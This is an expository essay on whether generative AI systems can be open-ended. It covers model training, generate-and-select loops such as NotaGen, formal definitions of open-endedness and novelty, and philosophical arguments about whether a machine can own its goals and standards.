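# Open-endedness in generative AI: own goals, own judgement and the power to restructure

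## The claim about generative AI and the terms it uses

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, music, computer code or other data resembling the examples it learned from. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An artifact is anything a system produces, such as an image, a program, a proof or a skill. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) formally defines open-endedness in similar terms. Biological evolution and human science are the usual examples of open-ended processes. Some researchers hold that generative AI is not open-ended, and that making the same kind of model larger would not make it so.

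Their reasons concern where a model's material, goals and standards come from, so it helps to know first how developers build one.

### How a model learns and produces

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a model of written music, characters of notation. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, determine those probabilities, and pretraining sets the weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Over a whole text it minimises

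$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

Suppose a half-trained model of melodies is given the notes C, D, E and assigns the next note a probability of 50% for F, 30% for G, 15% for C and 5% for F sharp. The next note in the training data is G, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If an adjustment to the model raises the probability of G to 40%, the loss falls to about 0.92. The calculation uses G because somebody wrote it, whether or not it was a good choice.

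To generate, a program draws one token from the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. With the same weights, the F sharp in the example comes up about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 12% at 2. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) emphasises this difference between what a model has learned and the samples people see. Lin argues that bland output usually reflects a product's settings and later training, and does not show that the model learned only an average.

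Most models that people use have had further training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter stages of the same kind took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine. Those later stages began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model practises next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and good responses.

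Preference training came next. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The last stage was training with a checker, an automatic evaluator that gives reliable verdicts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this method as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. The verifier might compare a numerical answer with the known one, or run a program against its tests.

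As Lin stresses, all these stages change the same weights, so preference training is not a removable filter over a neutral core. Once training ends, ordinary use does not change the weights.

### Generating, evaluating, selecting and changing

Sampling from a model is one step of a longer process. Psychologists often describe creative thinking in two stages, in which people first produce ideas freely, then pick out and refine the promising ones. *Cooking Up Creativity* (2025) starts from this description. Engineers build something similar as a loop of four steps. A generator proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them, a selection rule keeps some of them, and a final step changes the starting point for the next round. That change can range from a revised draft to new model weights.

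Donahue, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a generative model to Hookpad, a web editor for songwriters, and describe it in *Hookpad Aria*. The songwriter marks the bars that need a tune and sets the key, metre and tempo. The model can generate an unlimited number of alternatives, and the songwriter listens to them and accepts one or none. In roughly its first year, the model made 318,000 suggestions to some 3,000 people, who accepted 74,000 of them, or just under a quarter. The eight users whom the team interviewed rarely kept a suggestion verbatim. So the model generates, and a person does the evaluating and selecting and much of the changing. Accepting a phrase changes the song but not the model. The editor logs each choice, but the team was still only planning to train on those choices when it wrote the paper.

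Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NotaGen*, took the person out of the inner loop. They pretrained a model on 1.6 million pieces of music in text notation and fine-tuned it on 8,948 classical works by 152 composers, each with a label for period, composer and instruments. Then the loop starts. Under a label such as "Baroque, Bach, keyboard" the model generates a set of pieces. A second model, CLaMP 2, converts each piece into a list of numbers $z$ that summarises its musical character, and the score is the cosine similarity between that list and $\bar z$, the average list for the human works under the same label:

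$$c = \frac{z \cdot \bar z}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert \bar z\rVert}$$

The top tenth of the pieces become the chosen examples and the bottom tenth the rejected ones. A variant of DPO adjusts the model's weights to favour the chosen examples over the rejected ones, while a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round keeps the new version from drifting far. The updated model then generates a new set of pieces.

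Nobody has to listen to the music during a round, and this time the model itself changes. But people wrote the labels, picked CLaMP 2 and set the ten per cent cuts. The algorithm computes the average of the human works only once, before the first round. A piece quite unlike Bach's work scores badly under his label, however good it is.

### The argument and who makes it

Different authors stress different parts of the case against generative AI. Put together, it has five premises.

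1. A generative model recombines parts and patterns that it learned from its training data.
2. Its goals come from outside.
3. So do the standards that decide which of its outputs are good.
4. It cannot make a lasting change to the concepts with which it works.
5. Open-endedness needs more than recombination under supplied goals and standards.

Therefore generative AI systems are not open-ended.

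*From Generative AI to Innovative AI* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2025) states nearly all of the claim. According to the paper, current models interpolate and recombine existing patterns, depend on prompts and user guidance, have no curiosity, do not set their own goals, and lack any mechanism for open-ended ideas beyond their training data.

Some writers who are not critics of generative AI also support the first premise. Lin's paper, which sets out to correct slogans such as "stochastic parrots", describes most outputs as recombinations of patterns from many sources, to defend them against the charge of copying. The argument needs the stronger claim that the model does nothing *except* recombine. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a version of that claim. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants that models find patterns in data and can derive theorems from axioms, but calls them "structurally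 incapable" of the leap that produces new axioms. The paper's test case is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly, and the one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and so nothing to push it towards a new account of space and time. This argument is as relevant to premise 4 as to premise 1.

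Richard Sutton is the most quotable critic on goals and standards. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this does not count, because predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model could not learn from a conversation that it had gone wrong. On this view, premise 3 follows from premise 2.

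Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, defends premise 3 separately in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Laboratories now train models partly on machine-generated data, but Javed argues that this still relies on human judgement because people decide which of those data are good. His interviewer objected that the training loss could be used to decide this, since it shows how much each dataset helps. Javed replied by asking who would produce the data if all the engineers went on holiday. His reply is more about who runs the process than who scores the result, so it seems to me that it only partly answers the objection.

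In the same conversation, Sutton states premise 4: "Their weights never change." He says that a great deal of concept formation went into making the model, but that this process then stopped. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, add that a model may find a useful abstraction during a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. They count this loss among the obstacles to inventing and keeping new concepts, which they call the vocabulary gap.

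Premise 5 is about open-endedness rather than AI, and its defenders differ on how much open-endedness requires. For Cao and Yang, recombination presupposes that the units already exist, so an open-ended system must also be able to create units and revise the tests by which it judges them. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) requires that the system's goals themselves be open to evaluation and change. Its example is a population of agents with fixed values who stop trying to improve once they have met their basic needs, because those values give them no way to recognise the worth of making fire by friction. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) argues similarly that novelty is not enough for creativity, since a large model can produce it by "statistical recombination". But creativity is a different question from open-endedness, because a melody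 can be creative even if the process that produced it soon stops producing anything new.

Much depends on whether open-endedness is defined by output or by inner workings. Cao and Yang note that a definition by output concerns whether the stream of new and learnable artifacts continues, while they ask which internal operation could sustain it. Under a definition by output, premise 5 becomes an empirical conjecture, which might be false, that a process confined to recombination under fixed goals will eventually stop surprising its observer.

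### Four things the word "system" may mean

The conclusion speaks of systems, and people use the word for at least four things.

The narrowest is the bare model, which consists of the weights and the computation that turns a context into probabilities. Premise 4 is true of the bare model almost by definition, because the weights don't change in ordinary use.

Most people use a model with tools and memory. Lin separates three places where such a product can hold information: the weights, the current context, and external stores such as logs and databases. Tools change what the product can do but, as Lin notes, leave the predictor unchanged. GeneGPT, a language model with access to public genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A definition that the model writes to an external store may still be there next month,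 which weakens the complaint that its abstractions vanish with the conversation. It is harder to say whether a stored note amounts to a new concept. Cao and Yang want a system to reuse a new concept across many tasks and eventually absorb it into the model.

A wider boundary includes a search or training loop. FunSearch couples a language model with an automatic evaluator to look for new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, a later system that evolves candidate solutions in a similar way, was tested on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on several. This kind of search can run without changing the model's weights, while NotaGen's training loop updates them every round. With the evaluator now part of the system, the word "outside" in premises 2 and 3 is ambiguous, because a critic could mean where the evaluator runs or where its standard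 came from. CLaMP 2, for example, runs inside NotaGen's loop, but its scores are based on an average of works by human composers.

The widest sense covers the laboratory and its people, who choose the data, build the evaluators and train the next model. Javed concedes in the Sequoia Capital interview that the company behind the code editor Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model in batches, from the behaviour of many users. He thinks this is inefficient, since no single user can teach the model anything specific, but he accepts it as continual learning. A company like that, taken as a whole, does make lasting changes to its model. It also includes people with purposes and tastes, as does the combination of an artist and an image generator. Lin cites Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images for one exhibition and showed about 20. If Miller is part of the system,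 premises 2 and 3 both fail, but only because he brought the goals and the taste.

So a premise can be true of one of these things and false of another, and the argument is valid only if "system" means the same thing throughout. In practice the meaning shifts. Patel pointed out that a model with further training had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that it surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton allowed that such systems can have a goal in mathematics, and said they are "in some way given that goal". The discussion had moved from the bare model to the training loop, and the objection had changed from the system having no goal to its goal being somebody else's.

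Cao and Yang make a more careful claim. They rank systems by how much of their own framework they can change, with ordinary assistants at the lowest level, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve at the next, and programs that build up libraries of reusable code or automate parts of research above those. They place no system at the top level. They argue that longer contexts, more computation and better scaffolding (the software around a model) improve the search but don't necessarily bring a system closer to changing the framework in which it searches. This extends the conclusion to the third sense of "system", where frozen weights no longer support it. There, the conclusion needs evidence that the basic units and the evaluators stay fixed while the loop runs.

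## What open-endedness means

The term came into AI from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to build living or lifelike systems, mostly in software. Their main example of open-endedness is natural evolution, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) call a "never-ending algorithm" in *Open-endedness*. Seen as a computation, evolution on Earth is a single run that has produced new forms for billions of years. Most evolutionary programs run for perhaps a couple of days, then converge on a solution or get stuck.

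### Tierra and the levelling-off problem

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known early attempt at open-ended evolution in a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The machine made occasional errors, so the copies varied, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote no formula for fitness, so programs became common by copying themselves well. He thought this was essential because he considered simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions "dead ended". Parasites soon evolved, followed by programs immune to them and by parasites of the parasites. Ray described the result as open-ended evolution.

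Tierra and a similar system, Avida, start out diverse but "ultimately peter out", according to Standish in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. Standish also measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, which is roughly how much of a program's code can't change without changing its behaviour. During a run of six billion instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526, but complexity did not rise. The ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a 397-instruction descendant from late in the run contained about 34. Standish's explanation is that the programs quickly exhaust what a simple environment has to offer. A shortage of possible programs can't be the reason, since with 32 kinds of instruction there are about 10<sup>120</sup> programs of the ancestor's length alone.

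Researchers also disagreed about what to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed "activity statistics" for open-endedness, and an artificial world named Geb later met their highest standard. Stanley and colleagues recall that this satisfied few people, because observers saw little more than creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. Growth in complexity is also an awkward test, because life on Earth, the model case for open-endedness, might fail it. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that by several measures the fossil record shows almost no such growth over the last 550 million years, after an initial jump.

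### A definition based on prediction

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness in terms of how well an observer can predict what a system will produce.

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts, and $X_T$ is the artifact at time $T$. An observer $O$ who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ uses a statistical model $\hat X_t$ to predict later ones. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error in the model's prediction of $X_T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over any randomness in the artifacts.

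The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer stops learning at any time $t$, then for every artifact produced after $t$ there must be a later one that the observer would predict worse.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

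Here the artifact stays the same, and the observer's prediction of it must always improve as the observer sees more of the earlier artifacts. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold.

The formulas have no separate term for how interesting an artifact is, because the choice of loss covers it. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers wants to predict the methods, not the fonts, so the student's loss counts only errors about the methods. The observer must fix the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit them to the system.

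The losses below are invented. The observer has seen 10, 20 or 30 artifacts and tries to predict numbers 40, 50 and 60.

| Stream | Artifacts seen | Loss on no. 40 | Loss on no. 50 | Loss on no. 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeating pattern | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random digits | 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Random digits | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
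| Random digits | 30 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Growing mathematics | 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Growing mathematics | 20 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Growing mathematics | 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Novelty requires losses to keep rising along a row, though not necessarily at every step, and learnability requires them to decrease down a column. The repeating pattern isn't novel because each row is flat. Once the observer has worked out the pattern, it isn't learnable either, because a loss of zero can't fall any further.

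The random digits are learnable but not novel. The observer gradually learns that all ten digits are equally likely, and the loss falls towards ln 10, about 2.3, but no future digit is harder to predict than any other. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a television showing static. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep encountering novelty, but learnability fails because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

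The mathematics passes on both, as far as nine numbers can show. Later theorems are harder to foresee, and knowing the earlier ones helps.

The formulas classify at least one stream as open-ended when they shouldn't. In this stream, random numbers are scattered around a fixed average, and the scatter slowly widens. The observer estimates the average and uses squared error as the loss. Later numbers are harder to predict, and every number seen improves the estimate a little, so the stream meets both conditions even though it is only noise with growing variance. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a practical version might subtract an estimate of the irreducible noise from the loss, which would exclude this case.

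### AlphaGo, fixed training data and evolution

The paper's first positive example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. The artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training, where a policy is the program's whole way of choosing moves. Expert players find these policies novel because they include winning moves that a professional would rarely play. Experts can also learn from them, and have improved their results against the program by studying it. But training kept producing policies that beat people who had studied the earlier ones.

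The verdict depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play, and tried to predict only how each policy would score against it, would never be surprised. An average club player would eventually be unable to learn anything from the system's unusual play. A system can also pass the test without having explored everything. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

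The paper's example of a system that is not open-ended is a model trained on a fixed dataset. If the model could learn the distribution of that data, an observer could too, and the model's output would then stop being new to the observer. The argument is shorter for the bare model. With the same weights and prompt, every future sample has the same expected loss, so each row of the table would be flat, as it is for the random digits.

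Hughes and colleagues substantially qualify their negative verdict. It holds for an observer who can model the training data, which no human can, and they accept that a model may look open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough. They compare this to reading Wikipedia in order of difficulty, which stays open-ended until the reader starts to forget concepts such as the derivative. They also grant that developers retrain models on new data, and that a changing context "breaks the logic" of the argument. They write that a model could in principle use its context to recombine concepts in an open-ended way, given some external measure of validity. The verdict therefore applies to sampling from a fixed distribution, and a search or training loop around the same model has to be assessed separately.

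They write surprisingly little about evolution. They name it as an inspiration and as a reason to allow non-human observers, but they don't specify an observer or a loss for it.

### Rival definitions

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a weaker condition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, the process generates something new to that observer after $t$. Such a process therefore generates infinitely many distinct things. They apply this to agents that learn to reach goals, and call a learning problem open-ended if its goals come from an open-ended process. The goals may come from the environment or from the agent. An agent that generates all of its goals itself is autotelic.

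An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on forever passes this test, at least for an undemanding observer. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes it, because an observer who has seen the rule can predict every later goal. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either a stricter observer or a second level, at which the process also generates new *spaces* of goals. For example, a robot that sets itself longer and longer walks stays in one space, and it enters another when it starts setting itself goals about stacking blocks. Sigaud and colleagues admit that even generating new spaces can be trivial, and that their definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

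Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, level that last complaint at both definitions, and build their own on reward. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward of an action $A$. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs in order to reach that level:

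$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

Choosing among ten slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best one takes at most ln 10 units of information, however long the gambler plays. The paper's positive example is an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden fixed value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. It can always earn more, but only by learning about more switches.

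The environment in this example is open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, even though the reward rule never changes, the agent doesn't choose it, and every action is a combination of switches that were there from the start. This counts against the fifth premise of the case against generative AI, that open-endedness needs more than recombination under supplied goals and standards. But the example assumes an infinite supply of switches, which no real system has.

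Researchers in artificial life have instead sorted novelty by how much of a system's description it upsets. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds, adapting earlier work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others that resembles the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Take a simulated world of creatures that move like snakes:

- Exploratory novelty fits the current model of the system. It comes from recombining existing components or changing the values of existing parameters, such as the length of the body.
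- Expansive novelty needs a new model but no new concepts. Walking on legs would be an example if the description already includes movement over land.
- Transformational novelty brings in a new concept, as flight would in a world that had only ever had movement on the ground.

A system is open-ended with respect to one kind of novelty if it keeps producing useful novelties of that kind. Banzhaf and colleagues did not count the exploratory kind as open-ended. Taylor does, because the space of combinations may be so large that evolution couldn't visit every worthwhile point in it within the lifetime of the universe. So whether recombination is enough depends partly on whose definition one uses. But a large space doesn't guarantee continuing novelty. Tierra's programs stopped producing much of interest when nearly all of their space was still unvisited. Taylor also argues that transformational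 novelty can appear in an organism's behaviour while the space of possible genomes stays fixed, so fixed building blocks at one level don't rule out new concepts at another.

Two more recent proposals are stricter. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), a strongly open-ended system must change the effective rules by which it reaches future states, and the test is whether its novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed finite description generates. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) measures progress by whether a system builds more varied and deeper combinations from a smaller and more reusable set of basic units. On this account, recombination makes up most of progress and is not a defect.

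### How it differs from creativity

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires novelty and value, and some psychologists add surprise. The definition doesn't specify how long a process must go on. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) ask whether researchers would still call a system creative if it quickly ran out of new and valuable artifacts. The standard definition seems to allow it, but an open-endedness researcher would have to say that the system had failed.

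A system's output could also stay new and learnable forever without being worth much to anyone. Neither of Hughes and colleagues' conditions requires value, and they warn that an open-ended system in mathematics or biology might "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins. People can bring in value by choosing a loss that measures prediction error only on the features they care about, but a feature can be worth predicting without being good.

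Soros and colleagues conclude that open-endedness and creativity are not generally identical. Open-endedness is closer to what some researchers call generative creativity, the kind found in natural processes, which requires novelty but not value.

### Whether an experiment can check it

Sigaud and colleagues raise the obvious objection to their own definition, which is that an experimenter would have to wait forever. Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition has the same problem. It requires that an artifact that is harder to predict always comes later. No finite record can prove this, and none can refute it either, because the harder artifact could still appear. Learnability is slightly easier to test, since one clear case in which more history didn't improve prediction would refute it.

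One reply is to extrapolate from the number of new goals an agent discovers over time, as Sigaud and colleagues suggest. The agent is open-ended if the total grows steadily, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it approaches a constant. This test is practical but fragile. Suppose one agent finds on average 10/<i>k</i> new goals in round <i>k</i>, and another finds 10/<i>k</i><sup>1.1</sup>. After 100 rounds they have found about 52 and 43. The first total grows without limit while the second never passes 106, but it would be hard to tell from 100 rounds of noisy data which agent is open-ended.

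Hughes and colleagues give a better reply by stating a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended, with horizon $\tau$, if it meets the conditions for times before $\tau$. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty started to plateau after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with that horizon. The wording needs some repair, because no artifact that is harder to predict can follow the last one before the horizon within the period. A tester would have to apply the novelty condition only up to some earlier point. They also offer a looser version of learnability, in which more history only has to be unlikely to make the prediction worse.

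With a fixed horizon, a tester can measure the losses after naming the observer and the loss function, which makes the dependence on an observer less of a problem. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people to judge novelty and learnability, using a language model as the judge, or training a predictor on the stream of artifacts. Two laboratories with different observers may disagree about a system, but each can check the other's result.

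This drops the requirement that novelty never stop. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* points out that every physical system is finite, so no individual system can be an unbounded source of novelty, and the novelty must either run out or come in from outside. Nobody could show that evolution or human science is open-ended by the infinite standard either. Banzhaf and colleagues had similarly distinguished theoretical from effective open-endedness, and Taylor is interested in the effective kind. A fair comparison between a generative AI system and human researchers has to use the effective kind for both.

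### The argument from superintelligence

Hughes and colleagues also claim, in the title of their paper, that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as a system that can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outperforms humans across such a range must also be capable of it.

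This is a fairly strong argument about what a superintelligence could do, provided that the range of tasks includes making discoveries indefinitely. If the range is a long but finite list, a system might surpass every human at every task on it and stop there. The paper itself says that an AI-building algorithm whose objective was to pass the Turing test need not produce anything new after passing it.

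Under this definition, a system is open-ended for human observers only while they can still learn from it. A superintelligence whose work had become incomprehensible to them would no longer count as open-ended, even though it was no less capable. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat it as a reason to design systems that can explain what they produce.

They also expected that gains from scaling up models on passively collected data would soon plateau, and argued that a superintelligence would have to gather experience as it went along. They think anyone is unlikely to be able to collect a sufficient fixed dataset efficiently in advance, because people seldom record the false starts and revisions by which ideas develop, though they don't say such a dataset is impossible. This is a forecast about data, and the definition doesn't support it.

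Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, are less committed to a single route. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, describes four possible pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: further scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. They think developers may get past a shortage of good data relatively smoothly, by training on data that models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. This is close to the experience that Hughes and colleagues wanted, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues present it as an ordinary extension of current training.

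## What makes a goal or a standard a system's own

Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches is open-ended even though the agent never chose its reward rule. Most critics of generative AI also want endogenous evaluation, which is judgement by standards that the system itself forms, holds and can revise. When Richard Sutton said that a model trained on mathematics was "given" its goal, he was objecting to where the goal came from. That objection is different from complaining that a chatbot only acts when asked, or that it never permanently changes its standards.

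### Four tests of ownership

The word "endogenous" runs together at least four tests:

- **Origin.** Did the system form the standard, or did someone or something else supply it?
- **Location.** Does the system hold the standard, or does a separate evaluator hold it?
- **Initiative.** Does the standard guide what the system does when nobody prompts it?
- **Revision.** Can the system change the standard for reasons?

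A reason here is a consideration that bears on whether the standard is a good one. Suppose a composer learned as a student that parallel fifths are a mistake. She later works out that the rule exists to keep the voices distinct, decides she wants them to blend, and drops the rule. She has a reason in this sense, which she would lack if she dropped the rule just because a teacher told her to.

| System and standard | Origin | Location | Initiative | Revision |
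|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 °C | The householder | Inside | Yes, in a crude sense | No |
| Chess engine that tries to win | The rules of chess, though it may learn by self-play which positions are good | Inside | Only once someone starts a game | It can reassess a position but not the aim of winning |
| Language model with a reward learned from human ratings | Raters and developers | In a separate reward model during training, then as tendencies in the weights | Usually not, since someone sets the task | Within a conversation, but the change doesn't reach the weights |
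| Rat that looks for food | Evolution and experience | Inside | Yes | It learns to avoid a food that made it ill, though perhaps not for reasons |
| Person with a taste in music | Evolution, upbringing and culture | Inside | Yes | Sometimes |

None of the five passes the origin test outright, so origin alone can't separate people from machines. The location test is too easy, because even the thermostat passes it. The thermostat also passes a literal version of the initiative test, since it turns on the heating without being prompted.

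The philosophy paper *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* suggests a stricter version. It separates productivity, the ability to generate new structures by rules or other systems, from creativity, the use of that ability in ways that suit the situation without depending in a fixed way on identifiable stimuli. The temperature determines what a thermostat does, whereas a person in a cold room might light a fire, put on a jumper or go out. Adding randomness to a machine's choices would break its reliance on the stimulus, but to count as creative the choices would also have to suit the situation.

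Revision is the most demanding test, and even people revise only some of their standards at a time. The composer gave up the rule about fifths because she had another standard, the sound she wanted, which she didn't question at the time. A critic who requires a machine to revise all its standards at once is asking for something no person does.

### The argument from organisms

Some researchers think that no program could have goals of its own, however its developers trained it. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues this in detail, starting from metabolism. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes, which maintain the conditions the cell needs to keep making them. If this process stops, the cell falls apart.

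Because a cell can fail to keep itself going, things around it can be good or bad for it. If it also regulates its own boundary, it can respond to them, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. Roli and colleagues place the "transition from matter to mattering" here, and they don't think it takes consciousness or even a nervous system. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes the most basic norm that results, which is to do whatever keeps the organism alive.

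Affordances are the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. According to Roli and colleagues, nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking a coconut takes a hard corner. New uses also suggest new goals, which create further uses. Jaeger and colleagues call such an environment a "large world", in which most problems are ill-defined. An organism has to work out what is relevant before it can reason about anything, and it can judge relevance only because some things matter to it.

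The last premise is that a program can only produce combinations of the kinds of data and operations its programmer specified. Roli and colleagues compare this to LEGO. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but people with sticky tape and a cutter can make pieces and joins that the rules of the bricks don't cover. The researchers conclude that programs can't discover new affordances or have goals, and so can't achieve general intelligence or open-ended evolution. They don't rule this out for machines built from living cells. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger predicts that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

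The weak step is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no program can find them". A short program can print prime numbers that nobody has ever written down, so a program can produce results that its programmer never listed. Roli and colleagues would say that the primes were implicit in the program. They treat neural networks the same way, arguing that the algorithm and the training set-up implicitly fix a network's categories even though nobody writes them out. But if everything a program finds was implicit from the start, no discovery could count against the claim. A crow's invention of a tool could equally be called implicit in its brain and surroundings. Treating the crow differently requires assuming that its brain does something no program can do, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

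They also point to artificial life, where programs such as those in Tierra stopped innovating, and they attribute this to a lack of real agency. Standish attributed it to a simple environment, and the stalled runs are consistent with both explanations.

They also do not accept surprise as evidence of real novelty. A chess program can surprise its opponent with moves that still follow from its rules. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, return to this contrast between unpredictable output and possibilities that nobody can state in advance. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness using only an observer's prediction error, so a program could meet their definition and still have what Roli and colleagues would call a fixed space of possibilities.

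### Lerchner on computation and meaning

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) is about consciousness, but its argument, which starts from the nature of computation, is also relevant to who owns a standard. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says the paper doesn't represent the company's views.

Suppose a chip goes from one pattern of voltages, $p$, to another, $p'$. On the usual account, it carries out a step of a computation from abstract state $A$ to abstract state $A'$ if there is a mapping $f$ such that

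$$f(p)=A \quad\text{and}\quad f(p')=A'$$

Lerchner asks where $f$ comes from. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours any of these. Someone has to assign the meaning, and Lerchner argues that this "mapmaker" must already have experiences from which to form concepts. On this argument, computation can't create an experiencing subject, because it needs an existing one to give it meaning. Adding sensors and motors doesn't change this, just as connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into the atmosphere.

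By the same reasoning, a number in a computer's memory is a reward only because people interpret it as one. Any standard a machine uses would then belong to the people who built the machine, wherever the number is stored.

But in the music system NotaGen, the numerical score given to a piece affects how the model's weights change, however anyone interprets the voltages. So even if Lerchner is right about meaning, a standard inside a machine can steer what it produces. Lerchner accepts that developers may build a highly capable general intelligence, but expects it to be a tool without feelings. The paper doesn't limit consciousness to living things, and allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution might have it. Roli and colleagues deny that programs can reach general intelligence, so only their argument challenges open-endedness defined by output.

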